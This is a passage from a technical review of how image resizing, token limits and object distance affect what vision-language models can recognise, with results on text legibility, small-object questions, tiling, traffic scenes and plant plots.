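The closest work on focal blur is *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022), which presents a set of 20 realistic image alterations, including near-focus and far-focus versions of existing photographs. The software divides a scene into layers by distance, selects a part to keep sharp, blurs each other layer according to its distance from that part, and recombines the layers. ImageNet photographs have no recorded distances, so a neural network estimates them.

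The blur is fairly realistic. On 200 images, a network's errors on images blurred this way correlated at 0.80 with its errors on versions made with Adobe After Effects, a commercial editing program. But rendering can only add blur, so if the background of the original close-up is already blurred, the far-focus version blurs the subject too and nothing is sharp.

ImageNet classifiers, including those trained to resist image damage, made many more mistakes on the altered photographs. Kar and colleagues report an average over several alterations, including fog, so the result does not show how many of the added mistakes came from focus. It also does not involve digital zoom. Their collection also includes a change of object distance, rendered by moving a virtual camera through 3D scans of rooms, which keeps the real surroundings. This method would suit the proposed experiment well, but it needs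 a 3D model of the scene, which ImageNet photographs lack.

They did train networks with rendered focal blur, camera motion and lighting changes to estimate which way each surface in a picture faces. Adding these 3D versions to ordinary augmentation reduced the error from 6.50 to 4.94 degrees on the After Effects images, but raised it slightly, from 23.67 to 24.65 degrees, on an independent set of real photographs. Preparing 128 images took 0.87 seconds with rendered focal blur and 0.54 seconds with uniform blur, so the method is fast enough for ordinary training. Developers could use it to blur the ears in an enlarged crop of a dog while leaving the nose as it is.

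## Small and distant objects in systems in use

Most commercial AI services shrink large photographs before the model processes them, and users rarely control the final size. A distant object can therefore lose detail that the camera captured. A wrong answer about such an object may come from this lost detail, a shortage of distant objects in the training images, or both.

### How services resize photographs

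Vision-language models process an image as patches called tokens, and each service limits the number of tokens per image. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out these limits for four vendors and checked them against the token counts that the services reported.

| Service | Setting | Limit | Result for a photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Default | Long side of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens | 2,212 × 1,659 pixels |
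| Gemini | Default | 1,120 tokens | Long side of about 2,300 pixels (estimated) |
| OpenAI | Default | Keeps full size, rejects images above 30,000 patches | 4,000 × 3,000 pixels |
| OpenAI | High | 2,500 patches | 1,824 × 1,368 pixels |
| Qwen | Host's default | 16,384 tokens | 4,000 × 3,008 pixels |

If a camera with 8,000 × 6,000 pixels and the same field of view as the earlier one photographs the dog from 50 m, the dog spans 80 pixels instead of 10. Resizing the photograph to Claude's limit shrinks the dog to about 22 pixels, less than the width of one 28-pixel token, and resizing it to Qwen's limit shrinks the dog to about 47. OpenAI's default rejects the photograph because it would need about 47,000 patches.

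### Measuring the smallest readable text

Vohra and Xu measured how much detail survives by asking the models to read random five-character codes. Each image showed one code on a small white label, with a thick red ring around it to make the label easy to find. The capital letters were between 4 and 128 pixels high, and the plain grey background, or canvas, was between 1,024 and 8,000 pixels wide. They used 20 codes for each combination of letter height and canvas width, and counted an answer as correct only if all five characters were right.

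For each canvas, they fitted a curve to the share of codes that a model read correctly at letter height h:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b ln h))).

The readable size is the height at which p(h) is 50%, which is e^(−a/b). The table gives this height in pixels of the original image, using each service's default setting except for Gemini. The Gemini figure uses the "high" setting, which has the same token limit as the default.

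| Model | 1,024-pixel canvas | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

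For Claude, shrinking explains much of the increase. Vohra and Xu also tested a lower limit of 1,568 tokens, which earlier Claude models used. On the two largest canvases, this limit keeps 1.74 times fewer pixels along each side, so the readable size should grow by a factor of 1.74 if only shrinking matters. It grew by a factor of 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the 8,000-pixel canvas, but only about 1.55 for both on the 4,096-pixel canvas.

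Gemini keeps more detail than expected from its token count. At the high setting, Flash could read letters 0.15 of a token high on the smallest canvas and 0.06 of a token high on the largest. Vohra and Xu infer that the service shrinks large images to a fixed width of roughly 2,300 to 2,600 pixels, so that each token covers a patch 60 to 70 pixels wide. Two services with equal token limits may therefore preserve different amounts of detail.

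Qwen's host did not shrink the three smaller canvases, so the letters kept all their pixels but filled a smaller share of the image as the canvas grew. The smallest readable letter size still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. The embeddings in the grey-canvas test by Meivar and colleagues drifted in a similar way, and an unfamiliar input size may be part of the cause in both tests.

### Small objects in real photographs

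Reading a printed code is a narrower task than recognising an object in a cluttered scene, so Vohra and Xu also asked the models 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. The questions came from three public test sets and covered everyday scenes, satellite and aerial pictures, and images from monitoring cameras. Each question had an added option, "not enough detail to tell". Choosing it counted as a wrong answer, as did rejecting the photograph.

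Researchers compared sending the model the whole photograph with two ways of zooming in. Tiling sends an overview together with four or nine overlapping pieces cut from the original. In the two-step zoom, the model first selects a region, and the software then sends that region at its original resolution along with the overview.

| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
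| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

The OpenAI models scored low on whole photographs largely because the service rejected the photographs for 215 of the 601 questions. On the accepted photographs, Sol was right 79.0% of the time.

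Claude's service shrank the photograph for 297 questions and kept it at full size for 304, so the results help separate the effect of lost pixels from other causes. Tiles raised Sonnet's accuracy by 17.2 percentage points on the shrunken photographs and 5.3 points on the full-size ones, and Haiku's by 16.8 and 12.2 points. About a quarter of Sonnet's total gain and over two-fifths of Haiku's came from photographs that had lost no pixels. Vohra and Xu suggest that tiles also help because a small object fills more of each one.

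The objects were also larger than the smallest readable letters. In the one test set that marks where each object is, the median object was 36 pixels across its shorter side, yet tiles still raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 8 to 18 points. Vohra and Xu designed a check to zoom in only when a detail 16 pixels high became unreadable, but for Claude and Gemini it almost never triggered and missed most of the gain. An object evidently needs many more pixels than a letter does, at least for the kinds of question in these sets.

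### Answers when the detail is missing

For each model, Vohra and Xu then selected the questions that it answered correctly with tiles but incorrectly with the whole photograph. In these cases, the original file contained the necessary detail, but the whole-photo input had most likely lost it. The models output their confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Could not tell | Wrong, confidence below 70 | Wrong, confidence 70 or more |
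|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

Software can use Claude's doubts to decide which photographs to tile. If it sends tiles only after Claude answers that it cannot tell or gives a confidence below 70, accuracy is within 1.4 points of the accuracy from tiling every photograph, with 62% to 70% of the image tokens. With the same procedure, Gemini was 2.7 to 3.7 points less accurate than when every photograph was tiled, because it expressed doubt less often.

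These figures are a partial measure of calibration, because they cover only questions that the model got wrong with the whole photograph. Chance also plays a part. Each model got between 8 and 37 questions right with the whole photograph but wrong with tiles, and Vohra and Xu collected only one answer per question and method.

The form of the question probably matters too. When letters were less than half the readable size, the models rarely reported reading the code. In 98% of these cases, Sonnet and Sol reported high confidence that it was unreadable. Vohra and Xu think multiple-choice questions encourage models to guess because they always offer a plausible answer, whereas a code gives them little basis for a guess.

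### Tokens per object and work per call

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* that four factors independently lower the models' accuracy: poor object quality, small object size, distracting objects and the object's position in the image.

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, reduce the problem to two quantities. S is the number of tokens that an object spans along each side. L is the amount that the model has to search and report in one call, meaning one request to the service. S follows from the image size and the service's rules:

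S = m × s / t.

Here m is the object's side in the original image (strictly, the square root of its width times its height), s is the image's resizing factor, and t is the side of a token in pixels. For the dog that spans 80 pixels in the original photograph, S for Claude is 80 × 0.28 / 28 = 0.8.

Their main example is an architectural drawing of 11,236 × 7,698 pixels, with symbols 74 pixels wide. A limit of 2,500 tokens, each 32 pixels wide, shrinks the symbols to about 13 pixels, so S is 0.4. To estimate the cost of a larger S, divide the image into squares the size of one symbol. There are WH/m² of them in an image of W × H pixels, and each needs S² tokens, so the total is at least

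(WH / m²) × S².

For S = 1.5, this comes to about 35,000 tokens. The token count grows with the square of S, so doubling a service's token limit raises the largest possible S by only 41%.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of S by changing Gemini 3.8's token limit while sending the same pixels each time. For objects 8 pixels wide, recall (the share of the objects present that the model found) rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and then 0.71 as the limit increased. However, a higher limit may also have let more of the image's detail reach the model.

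Two tests added content to an image while keeping object size fixed. In the first, Qwen3-VL found both objects when an image held two, but only 22% of them when it held 96. In the second, packing eight tiles of a drawing into one image lowered GPT-5.6's recall from 0.77 to 0.47, even though half of these images had no more than four symbols to report. Each symbol still had as many tokens as before, so the extra lines and look-alikes most likely caused the drop.

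Newer models need fewer tokens per object. On simple test images, each given about 1,090 tokens, Gemini 3.8 needed S = 0.76 to reach 0.9 in both recall and precision (the share of reported objects that are real), while Gemini 4 needed 0.29. The improvement could plausibly come from changes in training, in the network, or in how each token encodes its pixels. The comparison does not show whether Google added more images of small objects.

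### When splitting an image is safe

Tiles can also make results worse. Shi and colleagues prove that splitting does not lower expected recall under two geometric conditions:

1. No tile shows the objects at a smaller scale than the whole image would.
2. Neighbouring tiles overlap by at least the size of one object.

If tiles overlap enough, every object lies whole in at least one of them. The object gets at least as many tokens in that tile as in the whole image, with less other content around it. If more tokens and less surrounding content never hurt the model on average, it will find the object in the tile at least as often, so keeping the results from all the tiles does not lower expected recall. Precision can fall, because an object in the overlap can be detected twice and tiles can add false detections.

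Both conditions are easy to break. Cutting images into quarters without overlap left 9% to 19% of the objects in the data divided by a border. One common method rescales every drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles. For a huge drawing, this makes the symbols larger than they would be if the drawing were sent whole. But on a drawing of 2,489 × 1,301 pixels, it lowered S from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

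The assumption about the model can also fail. GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode gave each symbol more tokens, but its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 0.89 to 0.33 on 14 large drawings. Shi and colleagues found four violations among 89 comparisons outside their controlled test, all with OpenAI models that received unusually large images. In the controlled test, 24 of 40 predicted differences were statistically significant, and none was significant in the opposite direction.

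On 34 drawings, splitting by these conditions at S = 1.5 or more raised recall from 0.62 to 0.90 for Gemini 3.8 and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Gemini 4. GPT-6.1 found 97% of the symbols without splitting. Splitting used 5.2 to 8.6 times as many input tokens. Most of this evidence concerns drawings and floor plans, but tiles at an unchanged scale also helped on photographs of many similar objects, raising F1 for small objects by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tiles changed neither the objects' pixels nor their apparent size, so the gain must have come from having less other content in each image.

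### Traffic scenes from 5 to 50 m

A car needs to recognise a pedestrian early enough to brake, and its computer can run only fairly small models. Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) built a test for this situation, called DTPQA, in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*. It has 9,368 questions about simulated street scenes and 9,781 about real ones, with the object between 5 and 50 m away. In most of the simulated scenes, only the object's distance changes.

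The study tested nine small models that were among the best available in March 2025, and one large model. For comparison, 23 people each answered 62 questions, one for every combination of task and distance. The table shows accuracy on the simulated scenes, averaged over distance.

| Task | Guessing | Best small model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a pedestrian crossing? | 50.0% | 71.5% | 95.7% |
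| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50.0% | 60.3% | 97.1% |
| How many pedestrians are there? | 20.0% | 61.0% | 81.4% |
| Which of the truck's indicators is on? | 33.3% | 47.8% | 80.4% |
| What colour is the traffic light? | 33.3% | 82.4% | 93.9% |
| Which traffic sign is it? | 20.0% | 86.4% | 82.6% |

Across all simulated and real tasks, people averaged 84.7%, the best small models 59.4% and the large model 66.1%. The human figures are approximate because there were 23 answers for each task and distance, so one answer changes the result by 4.3 points. Some real pedestrians also lack labels in the source data, so a person who spotted one could be marked wrong.

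Most models became steadily worse with distance at detecting pedestrians, counting them and naming the colour of a traffic light. In the simulated scenes, people still detected pedestrians and named the light's colour accurately at long range. Those images therefore contained enough detail for both tasks, and the models either lost it in preprocessing or failed to use it. When the models missed a distant pedestrian, they tended to answer "no" or "zero", which pushed some scores below chance.

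In real scenes, no model could reliably identify which way a person was walking, even at 5 m. Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost always answered that no pedestrian was crossing, yet it counted pedestrians better than any other small model.

Theodoridis and colleagues did not test why the models fail, but two of their comparisons suggest that lost pixels are not the whole explanation. Ovis2-1B and Ovis2-2B use the same image encoder with different language models, but scored 33.6% and 71.5% at detecting simulated pedestrians. Further training raised another model, InternVL2.5-2B, from 52.8% to 71.0% on the same task without changing its design. It still made no false reports on simulated roads without pedestrians, so it had not simply learned to answer "yes" more often. Unlike Tang and Jia's work with rendered objects, neither comparison varied how many distant objects the training images contained.

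### Apparent size mistaken for distance

The pinhole relation implies that a small object nearby and a large one far away can span the same number of pixels. A model that has learned to treat objects as distant when they span few pixels will often be right, but it will fail when a distant truck spans more pixels than a nearby bicycle.

In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut with rendered pictures of two objects in a tunnel. The distances stayed fixed while the farther object grew and the nearer one shrank. The models had to answer which object was closer. Their score is the average probability they gave the correct answer, so 0.5 means no preference. The researchers also fine-tuned three models on up to 2 million examples from existing spatial-relation datasets.

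| Model | Farther object smaller | Farther object larger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B, original | 0.609 | 0.553 | 0.057 |
| Molmo-7B, 400,000 examples | 0.656 | 0.532 | 0.124 |
| Molmo-7B, 2 million examples | 0.888 | 0.643 | 0.246 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, original | 0.530 | 0.487 | 0.043 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million examples | 0.895 | 0.689 | 0.207 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.804 | 0.743 | 0.061 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap in Molmo and NVILA, which means that their answers depended more on apparent size. With 2 million examples, both models improved even when size was misleading, though they improved much more when it was helpful. With 400,000 examples, Molmo's score fell when the farther object was larger. A third model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had almost no gap, but only because its scores stayed close to chance throughout.

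RoboRefer started from the same base model as NVILA and reached a similar average score with a much smaller gap. Its training used over 20 million examples, some with measured depth, so more varied training may weaken the shortcut. However, the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller gap to any one difference.

Min and colleagues mostly study a related shortcut, the assumption that things higher in a picture are farther away. In one standard test set, this assumption was true for 80.9% of the questions about distance and clearly false for 10.7%. Both shortcuts usually give the right answer on ordinary photographs, so an average score on such photographs doesn't show whether a model relies on them.

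### Single plants in training, whole plots in use

In the PlantCLEF challenges, training and test images differ in distance by design. Participants train on photographs of individual plants, or parts of them, and have to name all the species in photographs of quadrats, small plots in which ecologists list every species to survey vegetation. *Overview of PlantCLEF 2024* (2025) explains that labelling enough quadrat photographs to cover thousands of species would take an enormous amount of expert work. Photographs of single plants are plentiful because users of identification apps such as Pl@ntNet regularly take them.

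*Overview of PlantCLEF 2025* (Martellucci, Goëau and colleagues, 2025) describes 1.4 million training images and 2,105 test images that contain about 400 species. A plot is usually 50 cm wide or covers one square metre. If a photograph of a 50 cm plot is 3,000 pixels wide, a plant 5 cm across spans 300 pixels, enough to show its leaves clearly, but fills only 1% of the image. Shrinking the whole photograph to 224 pixels wide reduces the plant to 22 pixels. If software first crops a 600-pixel square around the plant and then shrinks the crop to 224 pixels, the plant spans 112 pixels, much like the main object in an ordinary training photograph.

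The 2026 round uses the same data. One entry, *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026), runs a vision transformer on the plots at several scales. It also uses earlier and later visits to the same place, which exist for about three-quarters of the test photographs.

A low score in this challenge could have causes other than distance. Plants in a plot overlap, many are not in flower, and the model has to predict an unknown number of species. The training set also has close-ups of flowers and leaves, so a tile can match a training image in scale but show a part of the plant that is of little use for identifying the species.

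### What zooming in at test time can restore

Cropping works because it changes the input to suit the network. When the whole 8,000-pixel photograph is shrunk to fit a classifier's 224-pixel input, the dog at 50 m spans just over 2 pixels. When a crop 400 pixels wide is resized to the same input, the dog spans 45 pixels, a fifth of the width, as it does in the photograph from 2.5 m. The classifier can then recognise it with what it learned from ordinary photographs.

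Cropping a photograph at test time doesn't change the classifier's weights, so it still fails on the same dog in the next uncropped photograph. Cropping also has to be repeated for every image and requires a way to choose where to crop. Taesiri and colleagues, for example, tried 324 reframings. Meivar and colleagues instead trained their encoder on shrunken pictures, and it handled the size difference without cropping each query.

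In the two-step zoom, the model must find the right region to enlarge, even though the object may be too small to recognise before zooming. Tiles avoid this search by covering the whole image, but the two-step zoom needed only about 40% as many image tokens.

Shi and colleagues also tested programs that let a model request several crops in turn. With GPT-5.6, F1 on large drawings was 0.97, compared with 0.91 using tiles. Changing one step at a time, they found that removing surroundings alone brought no significant gain. Enlarging the objects added 0.11 for GPT-5.6, and taking the crop from the original pixels added 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Requesting crops failed with Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL because the models often gave incorrect positions in the crop's coordinates. Only 64% and 21% of their points, respectively, landed on an object, compared with 95% and 70% when ordinary software converted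 the tile coordinates.

Cropping doesn't help if the camera didn't capture the detail. With the original 1,000-pixel camera, the same part of the scene is only 50 pixels wide. Software can enlarge the dog from 10 to 45 pixels, which gives it a familiar size, but this doesn't restore the missing detail in its eyes and fur. Enlargement may help a network use the few details captured, but a generator that invents plausible fur could make a wrong answer look better supported.

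A crop can also remove information needed to answer the question. One of the traffic questions asks whether a person is on the pavement, a crossing or the road, and a tight crop of the person would cut off the kerb and the markings. Vohra and Xu reduced this risk by adding a margin of 20% on each side and also sending the overview. Questions about distance are especially difficult because enlarging an object changes its apparent size and cropping removes its surroundings. A model with the tendencies that Min and colleagues measured would probably estimate that the enlarged object is closer than it is.
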